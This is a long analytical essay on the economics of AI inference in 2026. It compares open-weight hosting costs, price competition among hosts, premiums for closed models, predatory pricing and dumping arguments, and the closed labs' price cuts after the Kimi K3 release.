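A business can run a free model on its own machines, or buy access to it from a specialist host or a large cloud provider. The parameters are identical in each case, so the difference in cost comes from how busy the operator keeps its machines and how much it pays for them.

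A business that runs the model itself controls its data and settings, but it needs enough requests of its own to keep the machines busy. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost $3,072 a day at $2 an hour each, enough to buy about 228,000 email replies at Moonshot's price. At Patil's rent of $6.98 an hour per chip, the daily cost would buy about 794,000 replies.

Specialist hosts such as Together AI, Cerebras and Groq combine the demand of many such customers. According to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), they typically serve only open-weight models and compete on the speed and reliability of their hardware and software. The number of companies selling inference on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

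LMSYS's twelve servers would cost $4,608 a day at $2 per chip-hour. At the speeds LMSYS measured, they could produce about 17 million of the shop's replies a day, so a host would need about 1,700 shops sending ten thousand each to keep them fully used. That is a substantial business, but tiny compared with a leading lab's.

There is enough demand to fill many groups of that size. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that OpenRouter handled 58 trillion tokens in the week beginning 20 July 2026, including 13 trillion for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The other 45 trillion, mostly from open-weight models and smaller developers, come to 6.4 trillion a day, about eight times what DeepSeek's whole service processed on the day for which it published figures. But this demand is split among hosts. Twenty companies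 offering the same model must each fill their own machines, whereas a closed lab can concentrate all the demand for its model in far fewer places.

The large clouds, run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell access to both open-weight models and some closed ones. They own their chips and already have most large businesses as customers. Prices still vary widely across the market despite this scale. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the research non-profit MIRI, found that the most expensive host of an open-weight model often charges at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Since the model is the same, buyers who pay more must be paying for something else, such as speed, reliability or the convenience of an existing contract.

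### When a firm's own server pays

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a business must use somewhat more than 100 million tokens a day before renting a chip to run a small open-weight model costs less than paying for an API. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters on an A100 chip that rents for $3.07 an hour, or $2,241 a month. If an API charges $0.60 per million tokens, the business would have to use 3.7 billion tokens a month, or 124 million a day, to save enough to cover the rent. If the API charges $0.15, the figure rises to 498 million a day.

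Olympio and colleagues estimate that the server could produce only 288 million tokens a month, far short of either threshold. They suggest that a larger deployment might change the result, but if each server produced so little, adding servers would raise cost and output in proportion, and a million tokens would still cost $7.78. The estimate also looks much too low. It amounts to about 156 tokens a second, while Patil's results imply about 2,900 for a similar model on the same type of chip. At Patil's speed, a server that was busy 70 percent of the time would produce 5.3 billion tokens a month at $0.42 per million, which is cheaper than the $0.60 API but more expensive than the $0.15 one. The business would break even against the $0.60 API if its server were busy about half the time, including nights.

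Buying a cheap chip lowers the usage needed to break even. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) considers small firms using an RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card sold mainly for gaming. It calculates that a firm using a million tokens a day would need 8,772 days, or 24 years, to recover the card's price in savings over one cheap API. At 30 million tokens a day, the firm would need under ten months. The cheap API is a fairer comparison than Claude Opus 4.5, because a model that fits on a gaming card can't do everything Opus can. Opus costs $15 per million tokens, so 30 million a day would cost $450, and the card would pay for itself in less than a week.

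The most favourable estimate comes from a much larger user. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) puts the annual cost of serving the models behind a conversational assistant at roughly $200,000 on the operator's own machines and $6 million through a closed API. The $200,000 covers hardware and power but not engineers, and the $6 million is hard to reconcile with the assistant's stated volume. The assistant handles on the order of ten million exchanges a year, each with up to three requests of about 8,000 tokens read and 200 written. At the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, that would cost about $1.4 million. Three engineers at an assumed $300,000 each would use up three quarters of the saving. Running the models in-house may still be cheaper at this volume, but by much less than a factor of thirty.

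A business below these thresholds can pay a host to run the model instead, so the thresholds matter less to the survival of free models than they might seem to.

### When the machines run out

Scale only helps an operator with enough machines to serve its customers. Moonshot ran short of machines within days of launching K3. On 19 July 2026 it stopped accepting new subscriptions (Caixin, *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups*, 2026). The company said that requests in the first 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and brought its machines close to their limit (TechNode, *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions*, 2026). It kept the remaining capacity for existing subscribers.

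K3 was also slow. Taboga lists its speed as 33 tokens a second, against 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Large batches on scarce chips could explain this, but so could the model's size, and we can't tell which from the speeds alone. Taboga treats the pause as proof that publishing a strong model doesn't give a lab the capacity to serve it, and counts serving capacity among the advantages that protect established labs.

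But publishing the parameters solved part of Moonshot's problem. American export controls have restricted Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. In an interview for Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued that an open release lets a lab use computing capacity that other companies have already paid for. The shortage limited how many subscriptions Moonshot could sell, but within about a week of the pause customers could get K3 from other hosts.

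Those hosts need chips too. Mantell and Stewart summarised an estimate by two Epoch AI colleagues that, in mid-2026, the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. The colleagues warned that the two figures are difficult to compare. If both rates held for a year, demand would grow about three times as much as supply, so some of it would go unmet or buyers would have to pay more.

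Higher chip rents raise the cost of every token. A host that rents by the month would pay more almost at once, while a lab with a long contract would keep its old rate until the contract ended. A shortage therefore widens the leading labs' cost advantage. It also gives them less reason to cut prices, since a lab with more customers than it can serve gains nothing by attracting a host's customers. When a closed lab runs out of machines, its customers can turn only to the clouds it has licensed, whereas K3's customers can go to any company with 64 suitable chips to spare.

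## What can a lab charge when a rival's model is free?

Every company that hosts Kimi K3 sells the same product, because they all run the same files. Economists expect competition to push the price of such a product towards its marginal cost. If a host spends $0.10 on computing to complete a task and charges $0.20, another host can download the model, charge $0.18 and take the customers. The first host can then cut its price to $0.16, and the cuts end only when the price is close to $0.10.

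Hosts' costs differ because some have cheaper chips or busier machines. The price tends to settle at the cost of the most expensive host that customers still need, like supplier C in Stratechery's example, and the cheaper hosts keep the difference. A host with idle machines may charge less for a time, because it owes the rent on its chips either way and gains from any payment that more than covers the electricity.

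### How closely hosts follow the theory

Demirer and colleagues counted the companies selling each model on OpenRouter in the month to early December 2025. Most closed models had one seller, usually the lab itself, and none had more than five. Fourteen open-weight models had at least ten hosts, but 137 had only one and 32 had two, so price competition among hosts mainly affects the popular models.

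Hosts also changed their prices much more often than closed labs did. In an average week, 5.5 percent of open-weight prices changed, compared with 1.8 percent of closed ones. Weighted by tokens sold, the figures were 10.5 and 0.9 percent. Closed labs rarely changed the prices of their most popular models and instead released better models at the same price, as Anthropic did when Claude 4 Sonnet followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

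But hosts' prices for the same model did not converge. For some open-weight models, the standard deviation of prices across hosts was as much as 1.7 times the average. Faster hosts charged more, but Demirer and colleagues found no significant link between price and the other qualities they measured, such as the delay before an answer starts.

Customers' slowness to switch hosts may account for much of the remaining spread. Demirer and colleagues estimate from day-to-day price changes that a host that cuts its price by 1 percent sells only slightly more than 1 percent more tokens. If customers saw hosts as interchangeable, a small cut would bring in nearly all of them. Instead, a cut leaves the host's revenue about the same and raises its computing bill, so the host has little immediate reason to make one. The estimate covers only short-term reactions, and customers have more time to switch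 over months. Demirer and colleagues also could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. Competition pushes the prices of popular free models down towards marginal cost, but many hosts still charge some way above that floor.

### What extra quality is worth

A closed lab can charge more than a free model costs to use if its own model does better work. As a hypothetical example, suppose the open-weight model costs $0.10 per task and fails on 30 percent of tasks, while the closed model costs $0.60 and fails on 20 percent. The closed model costs $0.50 more per task and prevents one failure in every ten tasks, so the customer pays $5 for each failure avoided. If a person has to repair each failure, the closed model is cheaper overall only when a repair costs more than $5.

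The same calculation gives the highest price a lab can charge a particular customer:

highest closed price = open-weight price + (difference in failure rates × cost of repairing a failure)

| Cost of repairing a failure | Cost per finished task, open-weight | Cost per finished task, closed at $0.60 | Highest price the lab can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| $5 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $0.60 |
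| $40 | $12.10 | $8.60 | $4.10 |

A lab that charges everyone the same price has to choose between these groups. Suppose customers have 1,000 tasks, of which 900 cost $1 to repair and 100 cost $40, and the closed model costs the lab $0.15 per task to run. At just under $0.20 per task, the lab wins all 1,000 tasks and earns about $50. At just under $4.10, it wins only the 100 tasks that are expensive to repair but earns about $395. The lab could take the whole market without selling below cost, but it earns far more by leaving nine tenths of the tasks to the free model.

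Labs can also sell a cheap small model to one group and an expensive large one to the other. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a seller's most expensive model can be priced at 200 times its cheapest, a gap about ten times larger than the gap in costs. Labs therefore seem to set prices largely by what each group will pay. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, found the split this pricing would produce, with closed models doing the high-value work and open-weight models the high-volume, lower-value work.

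What a lab can charge depends on the customer. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, ran 100 legal tasks on Anthropic's Claude Opus and on Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that Opus passed 14 percent of them for $954. Kimi passed 11 percent as released and 15 percent after Harvey trained it further, and the further-trained version cost $84. If the original Kimi also cost $84, then Opus cost $870 more and passed three more tasks, or $290 for each extra success. A firm might pay that to save an hour or two of a lawyer's time. But the further-trained Kimi was both cheaper and slightly better than Opus, so Opus made sense on these tasks only for firms that couldn't spread the cost of the extra training over enough work.

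Closed models are more often worth their higher price in programming. Taboga cites a developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. If the programmer's time costs $100 an hour, the American model is worth the extra money once it saves about six minutes an hour. Interconnects describes coding agents, programs that write and test code largely on their own, as the first large market where customers will keep paying a substantial premium for a better model.

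The formula can't explain every premium. Demirer and colleagues found that an open-weight model cost 87 percent less than a closed model with the same test scores. Buyers of the closed model may have paid more because the tests miss real differences, or because they value the seller's reputation, privacy terms and support.

Customers can also use both models on the same job. If software can check answers cheaply, a company can send every task to the free model first and pass only the failures to the closed one. In the example, that costs $0.10 for each task plus $0.60 for the 30 percent that fail, or $0.28 on average. If the closed model can solve a third of those failures, the company gets the same 20 percent failure rate as it would from the closed model alone, for less than half the price. The lab is then paid for only three of every ten tasks. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, describes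 a Google agent that already picks a model for each job by quality and cost, though so far only from Google's and Anthropic's models. It also describes a small Microsoft model that routes requests.

### When both models improve

If both models get better at a fixed task, the premium shrinks, even if the open-weight model never catches up. Suppose both failure rates halve every year. After three years the free model fails on 3.75 percent of tasks and the closed one on 2.5 percent. The free model is still about seven months behind, but the difference in failure rates has fallen from 10 percentage points to 1.25. A customer who spends $5 repairing each failure would pay at most about six cents extra per task, down from 50 cents.

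A lab can keep its price premium by finding harder tasks where its model still leads. In Amazon's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly beat the closed model, Fable 5.2, on DeepSWE, so Fable earns no premium there. But Kimi trailed by almost 60 percentage points on very long tasks. If failing one of those tasks costs $500 of a person's time, a customer could pay almost $300 more per task for Fable and still save money.

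Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares free models to the small steel mills that appeared in the mid-1960s. The mills began with reinforcing bar, the lowest grade of steel, and cost a fifth to a seventh as much to build as a traditional plant. Over the following decades they moved into better grades, and the old producers kept retreating to higher ones. The comparison works well for tasks that free models can already do, but steelmakers eventually ran out of better grades, and AI labs may not run out of harder tasks so soon. How much the labs can earn from those tasks depends on the size of the market for them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) raised the possibility that the American labs' best models would become expensive niche products. That would happen if most paid work turned out to be fairly easy, or if repairing mistakes became cheap.

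### Selling below cost to drive the free models out

A rich lab could try to drive out hosts by selling below cost, a practice known as predatory pricing. *Wallace, Daniel v. Int'l Business* (Easterbrook, 2006), an American appeals court ruling, describes three stages: low prices, the exit of rivals who can no longer make a profit, and then monopoly prices. The seller needs the monopoly prices to earn back its earlier losses, so the scheme fails if rivals stay or return when prices rise.

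Suppose a lab has a small model that does a task as well as the free one, and both cost $0.10 per task to run. The lab charges $0.05 and handles a billion tasks a month. After a year it has lost $600 million, and the hosts have moved their chips to other work. To recover the money over the next year at the same volume, the lab has to charge $0.15. But nobody can withdraw published weights, so at any price well above $0.10 a host can load the old files and undercut the lab. Hosts can start quickly, as they did with K3, whereas a bankrupt steelworks would be much harder to restart because its owners would have sold the furnaces and its workers would have found other jobs.

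The lab might still gain something from its losses. Hosts can't return without chips, so a lab that had signed long contracts for most of the supply could keep its prices high for a while. Customers may also stay out of habit. Thompson observes in Stratechery that people tend to keep the coding tool they started with, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. He adds that whoever runs a model collects usage data that helps improve the next one. Low prices could be a reasonable way to buy customers and data, but the return would depend on the lab's future products, and other closed labs would be competing for the same customers.

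A lab with lower costs than the hosts can undercut them and still make a profit, so it has no losses to recoup. Thompson expects this outcome. It threatens free models more than predatory pricing does, but it depends on a lasting cost advantage, and hosts have been able to copy most of the savings that DeepSeek and others have published.

Low prices, whether predatory or not, could do more lasting harm to the developer of the next free model. Suppose every open-weight developer stops releasing models, and the best free model still fails 30 percent of the time while the closed model's failure rate falls from 20 percent to 5. A customer who spends $40 repairing each failure would then pay up to $10.10 for the closed model, compared with $4.10 before. The old weights would still limit the lab's price, but the limit would rise every time the lab improved its model, and the lab could recoup its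 losses after all.

Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) argues that open releases already discourage developers, even without pressure from the leading labs. An open release subsidises the developer's direct competitors, and a new company has no reason to spend billions on a model when it can use someone else's for free. K3's licence terms for large hosts may ease this problem for Moonshot, but they also weaken price competition among hosts, since Moonshot can ask the large ones for a share of their income.

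But a lab would profit from depriving open-weight developers of revenue only if nearly all of them stopped releasing open models. Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Amazon and Meta all published strong models in 2026, and they don't all depend on selling tokens. The lab would also bear the losses alone but share the gains with every other closed lab, and any of them could undercut it as soon as it raised its prices.

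### Is giving a model away a form of dumping?

Some people in the industry think the free models are the unfairly priced ones. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on chips and data centres. Chizhik (2026) explains the reasoning in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*. A lab pays for a training run in advance and earns the money back from the premium it charges while it is ahead. If the premium brought in a hypothetical $500 million a month, a six-month lead would pay for a $3 billion run, but a three-month lead would pay for only half of it. Ball expects private investors to give up eventually and leave governments to pay for the most advanced models, an outcome he called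 "full AI communism", as Scientific American reported.

Ball also attributed the Chinese releases partly to a national habit of "aggressive exports". Others have called the releases dumping, which means selling goods abroad below cost to damage another country's industry.

Ball works for a company that competes with free models, but some supporters of open models accept part of his argument. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that strong open-weight models cut the closed labs' profits. The labs then have less to reinvest, and investors will give them less money because they expect the companies to be worth less in the long run. He thinks this is good for society because it slows the development of the most powerful systems and brings capable AI to more businesses. He doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Chizhik reports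 a similar reply from Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, who counts faster adoption of AI as progress too. Ball conceded that open models help in the short term but stood by his view of the long term.

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, rejects the argument. He writes that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers switch, the extra quality wasn't worth the price, which is ordinary competition. But customers may be willing to pay for the best model during the few months when nothing else matches it, and those months may be too short to cover the cost of training. No company would then make the model, even if it were worth more to users than it cost. Governments grant patents and copyrights to address the same problem, by letting inventors charge above marginal cost for long enough to recover their fixed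 costs.

As of 2026, free models had not visibly reduced investment. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, put the largest American technology companies' expected capital spending for the year at $1 trillion. Stout also points out that investors can earn their money in other ways. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, and companies have built Android and much of the cloud business on top of it. The leading labs could similarly earn more from finished products, but Taboga warns that a company that depends mainly on selling access to its model may lose its margins before it has built those other businesses.

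An accusation of dumping is hard to prove. A trade-law complaint requires evidence that the seller charged too little and that this injured a domestic industry. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so a free download is below cost only if the cost includes training, and by that standard Amazon and Meta are dumping too. State subsidies would strengthen the complaint, but Artzi thinks outsiders probably can't work out how much Chinese labs depend on them.

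Stout mainly objects that a developer can't recover its losses by raising the price of something it has already given away. In the 2006 case, Easterbrook dismissed a similar complaint from Daniel Wallace, who wanted to sell an operating system and had sued IBM and two other companies on the grounds that nobody could compete with free Linux. Easterbrook replied that a licence that keeps a product free forever can't lead to monopoly prices, and that people willingly pay for better software when a free substitute exists, as users of Microsoft Office and Photoshop do.

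These replies are stronger against a charge of predatory pricing than against one of dumping. Antitrust law mainly protects consumers, who lose nothing unless prices later rise, whereas trade law protects domestic producers and doesn't require proof that the exporter will recover its losses. A free release also doesn't oblige the developer to publish its next model. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China can earn its money back on other products. In her account, Chinese companies give away the weights, sell the technology around them and profit from customers' dependence, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. That could work where a customer also gets its cloud service and chips from China. The dependence is weaker elsewhere because customers can run the same weights on American machines, and Shao and Graylin say many already pay American hosts to do so.

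### A price limit set by models few people use

Free models can hold down closed labs' prices even for customers who never use them. The customer whose repairs cost $40 always buys the closed model, which succeeds 80 percent of the time. If there were no free model and a person would otherwise do the whole task for $40, this customer would pay up to $32 for the closed model. Because a free model exists, the customer would pay at most $4.10.

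Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, explains this with the theory of contestable markets, in which even a monopolist has to keep its prices low if another company could enter the market, undercut it and leave without losing money. Alderson admits that the theory fits AI poorly, because it assumes that entrants have almost no sunk costs (costs they can't get back when they leave), and training is a very large one. But it fits hosts well, since they can rent chips, sell access to a free model for as long as that is profitable, and stop.

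Alderson expects that if the leading labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch, especially those with less demanding work. He compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which lower the price of older medicines, so the large drug companies earn their profits on newer treatments. Patience likewise writes that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price".

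*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored the prices of Chinese APIs since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to its models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that closed labs cut their prices after each major open release. That timing is consistent with open models pushing prices down, but closed labs also compete with one another. During the study period, market concentration fell from the equivalent of about two equal-sized sellers to about five, which would have lowered prices anyway. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) thinks the two labs were partly reacting to each other, but that neither would have cut a price by 80 percent without outside pressure.

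*State of AI* found that a model with a 10 percent lower price has only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. That figure compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it doesn't measure how usage would change if a lab raised the price of one model and left its quality unchanged. It therefore doesn't show that customers' threat to leave is too weak to limit what a lab can charge.

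Competition between closed labs can limit prices without any free models, so free models matter most where few closed labs remain or where those labs avoid undercutting each other. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* therefore proposes that middle-sized countries pool their money to build a shared open model, one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the race competitive. Public money may be the natural way to fund such a model, because customers who stay with a closed lab would benefit from its lower prices without paying the developer of the free model that brought them down.

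## Have the leading labs undercut open-weight models?

A free model can hold down closed labs' prices only while it remains a good alternative for the money. At the end of 2025 it clearly was one. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same test scores. Ten months later, Village, a company that sells data tools, worked out the most capable model a buyer could get at each of 201 budgets. But in its report, *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), that model was open-weight at 3 percent of the budgets, down from 41 percent in June.

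These results conflict less than they seem to. Demirer and colleagues compared the price per token across the models on sale in 2025. Village compared the cost per task among the best models of 2026, after three months of price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What researchers found in 2025

Demirer and colleagues used 152 models on OpenRouter to estimate how the price of reading a million tokens varied with a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Open-weight models were 85 to 91 percent cheaper than closed models with the same score, depending on which other features the researchers held constant. But this is an average, and prices for the same score could differ a hundredfold, so the average closed price includes expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid.

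In November 2026, The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones*, an automated analysis of OpenRouter's price list, found that the median closed model cost 5.6 times as much per token as the median open-weight one. The ratio had not measurably changed since 2023. The analysis doesn't adjust for quality, so it can't show which models were good value.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, came closer to measuring what a buyer pays. It multiplied each model's token prices at its cheapest host by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. It then plotted cost against errors on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as of November 2025. Open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle part of the price-performance frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both cost and quality. Closed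 models made up the end with the fewest errors.

So in late 2025 open-weight models were good value even when researchers counted every token. But GPQA-Diamond consists of single questions, and costs can be very different on the longer tasks that people now give to AI agents.

### Why the price of a token misleads

Taboga compares each model's token prices with the cost of running it through every test in the Intelligence Index. The figures are from around the time of Kimi K3's release in July 2026.

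| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the whole test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 (closed) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

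K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29 percent less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens during the tests, while the median model generated about 63 million. At $15 per million tokens, K3's output cost $1,950, four fifths of its total bill. Opus 4.8, a closed model, scored about the same and cost $3,753, so choosing K3 saved about 35 percent, far less than the 90 percent gap in token prices.

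The comparison between GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, is worse for open-weight models. Grok costs about 40 percent more per token, but running the tests on it cost 10 percent less. ZURB's *The open weight discount just evaporated*, which relays figures from the publisher Towards AI, attributes this to Grok using about 14,000 tokens per task, while GLM used about 43,000. Grok also scored higher, 54 against 51. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, matched GLM's score at $0.21 per task, against $0.37 for GLM.

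Token prices can also mislead in comparisons between models from the same lab. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Google's record of how models perform on 30 programming tasks, a full run cost $178 with GPT-6.1 Terra and $99.50 with GPT-6.1 Sol, although Terra is the smaller model and the two solved almost the same share of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 percent of the tasks to Sol's 29 percent, but its run cost $1,150. With only 30 tasks, that difference in success could be chance, but the elevenfold difference in cost is unlikely to be.

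Arize, a software company, and Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, tested ten models on 40 agent tasks in 2,400 runs. They concluded that buyers should compare models by cost per successful task and give little weight to whether a model is open or closed. Fireworks has an interest in persuading buyers to consider open models, but the advice would also favour a closed model that completes tasks cheaply.

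Coding agents make the two headline prices even less informative. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and the lab charges less for the part it has already processed and cached. Woolf puts these cache reads at 96 to 99 percent of a coding agent's token use. The study by Demirer and colleagues leaves out caching discounts because OpenRouter had only recently begun to report them.

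Suppose an agent uses a million tokens, of which 970,000 come from the cache, 20,000 are new text to read and 10,000 are written. On Anthropic's Fable 5, this would cost $1.67. Fable 5.1 kept the same headline prices but lowered the price of cache reads from $1 per million to $0.25, so the same work would cost $0.94, or 44 percent less. Woolf estimates a saving of 70 to 75 percent, but that would require cache reads to make up nearly all of the bill, not just nearly all of the tokens.

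### Three months of price cuts

Woolf lists the main changes between July and September 2026. Prices are in dollars per million tokens read, written and read from cache, in that order.

| Date | Model | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, replacing Fable 5 | 10 / 50 / 1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
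| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, replacing GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |

Anthropic also cancelled a planned September price rise for Sonnet 5, its mid-range model. *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a Financial Times report in which an industry insider described the American strategy as cutting prices in the middle of the range and holding them at the top. The table fits this description. The headline prices of Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model line, did not change.

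Kimi K3's price advantage over OpenAI disappeared quickly. Five weeks after Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20 percent for input tokens and a third for output tokens. That would reduce the cost of running Taboga's test suite on Sol from $3,443 to between $2,295 and $2,754, a range that includes K3's $2,437. By 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol cost a third less per token than K3 had at launch. Woolf found the new Sol about as good as GPT-6 Astra, a much larger OpenAI model that costs five times as much per token. Unless hosts had cut K3's price in the meantime, a buyer who chose it for its price in July could get a stronger closed model for less within eleven weeks.

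Customers also paid less per token. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests to many models, and Woolf reports that the average cost of a token there had fallen to 43 percent of its April level by October. Part of that fall came from customers switching to cheaper models. In August, when the average dropped by 23 percent, open-weight models handled most of the gateway's tokens for the first time (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). An index from Silicon Data, cited by 凤凰网, is much less affected by this switching because it covers only the major American labs. The price customers paid for those labs' models fell by almost a quarter between mid-July and mid-August.

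### How Village measured the best buy

Village gives each model a capability score based on public benchmarks and estimates its cost per task from what evaluators paid to run it. It expresses this cost relative to that of GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 model, at its high reasoning setting. It then sets 201 budgets, from 1 percent of GPT-5's cost to three times that cost, each about 3 percent larger than the one before. For any date, Village finds the most capable model released by then that fits each budget. The open-weight share is the percentage of budgets where that model is open-weight.

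Village calculated the share for the end of every quarter since early 2024:

| Year | End of March | End of June | End of September | End of December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6% | 42% | 19% | 32% |
| 2025 | 7% | 7% | 52% | 30% |
| 2026 | 26% | 41% | 20% | 3% (end of October) |

The 30 percent figure for the end of 2025 agrees fairly well with the MIT group's finding that open models held the cheap and middle parts of the frontier, so Village's results don't contradict the 2025 studies.

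The open share averages about 26 percent over the eleven quarter-ends, but single releases move it a lot. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the best buy at nearly half of all budgets in the week it came out in September 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash alone was the best buy at almost a third in June 2026. After each peak, the closed labs released cheaper models and the open share fell by roughly half or more within a quarter.

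The first of these cycles appears in 2024 prices. In May, DeepSeek released V2 and soon dropped its price to $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By August, OpenAI was selling GPT-4o mini at $0.15 and $0.60, and Google had cut Gemini 1.5 Flash to $0.075 and $0.30. Village's open share fell from 42 percent to 19 percent over the summer.

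DeepSeek's R1 was an exception. It cost over 90 percent less per output token than OpenAI's o1, according to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), and OpenAI later cut the price of its flagship by 80 percent. But at the end of March 2025, two months after R1 came out, open-weight models were the best buy at just 7 percent of budgets. Although o1 was the most famous closed model of its kind, other closed models offered more for the money than open-weight models at most prices.

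OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, displaced open-weight models at most of the budgets they had held in June. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 displaced them at others. A lab that releases a whole family of models at once can cover nearly every price, and OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models account for 11 of the 21 points on Village's October frontier.

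### How much weight the 3 percent can bear

The open share depends partly on the range of budgets. When Village widened the range to between 0.3 percent and ten times GPT-5's cost, the open share rose from 3 percent to 16. The original range makes up about 70 percent of the wider one, so its 3 percent open share contributes only 2 of the 16 points. No open-weight model is on the expensive half of the frontier, so the other 14 points must come from the added low budgets, which make up about 15 percent of the wider range. Open-weight models therefore win at more than nine tenths of budgets between 0.3 and 1 percent of GPT-5's cost. Some of these models are tiny, such as Google's Gemma 4 E4B, so part of the remaining open share comes from a leading lab.

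Narrowing the range, or leaving out models with few benchmark results, gave Village much the same pattern as its main result.

The measure also gives each budget entirely to one model. If a closed model is slightly more capable than an open one at the same price, the open model gets nothing, although most buyers would hardly notice the difference. The share therefore varies more than the models' real value does. Village also counts every budget equally, whether thousands of companies spend that much per task or none do. It uses the costs of hosted services, so a company that keeps its own machines busy might run an open model for less.

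Village's analysis advertises its own product, and its own models produced both the capability scores and the cost estimates. It publishes its method and its results under alternative assumptions, which makes the work more useful than most company research. Separate evidence supports the general direction of its findings. According to 凤凰网, Artificial Analysis found in August that GPT-5.6 Luna performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Flash but cost nearly twice as much per task, even after the 80 percent price cut. Six weeks later, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6 Luna at half the price or less. If the new model used a similar number of tokens, it would have cost about the same per task as V4 Flash, so any improvement in quality would put it ahead.

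The two are also close for the online shop. Ten thousand replies to customers' emails would cost $4.50 on GPT-6 Luna and $4.20 on V4 Flash, at the price Woolf gives for V4 Flash's launch in April. Small differences in how often each model fails, or how long it reasons before answering, could change which is cheaper. DeepSeek has since replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash, which Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported as cheaper and better on several benchmarks. V4.1 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter in September. DeepSeek was still competing closely for the cheapest work when Village found almost no budgets where an open model was the best choice.

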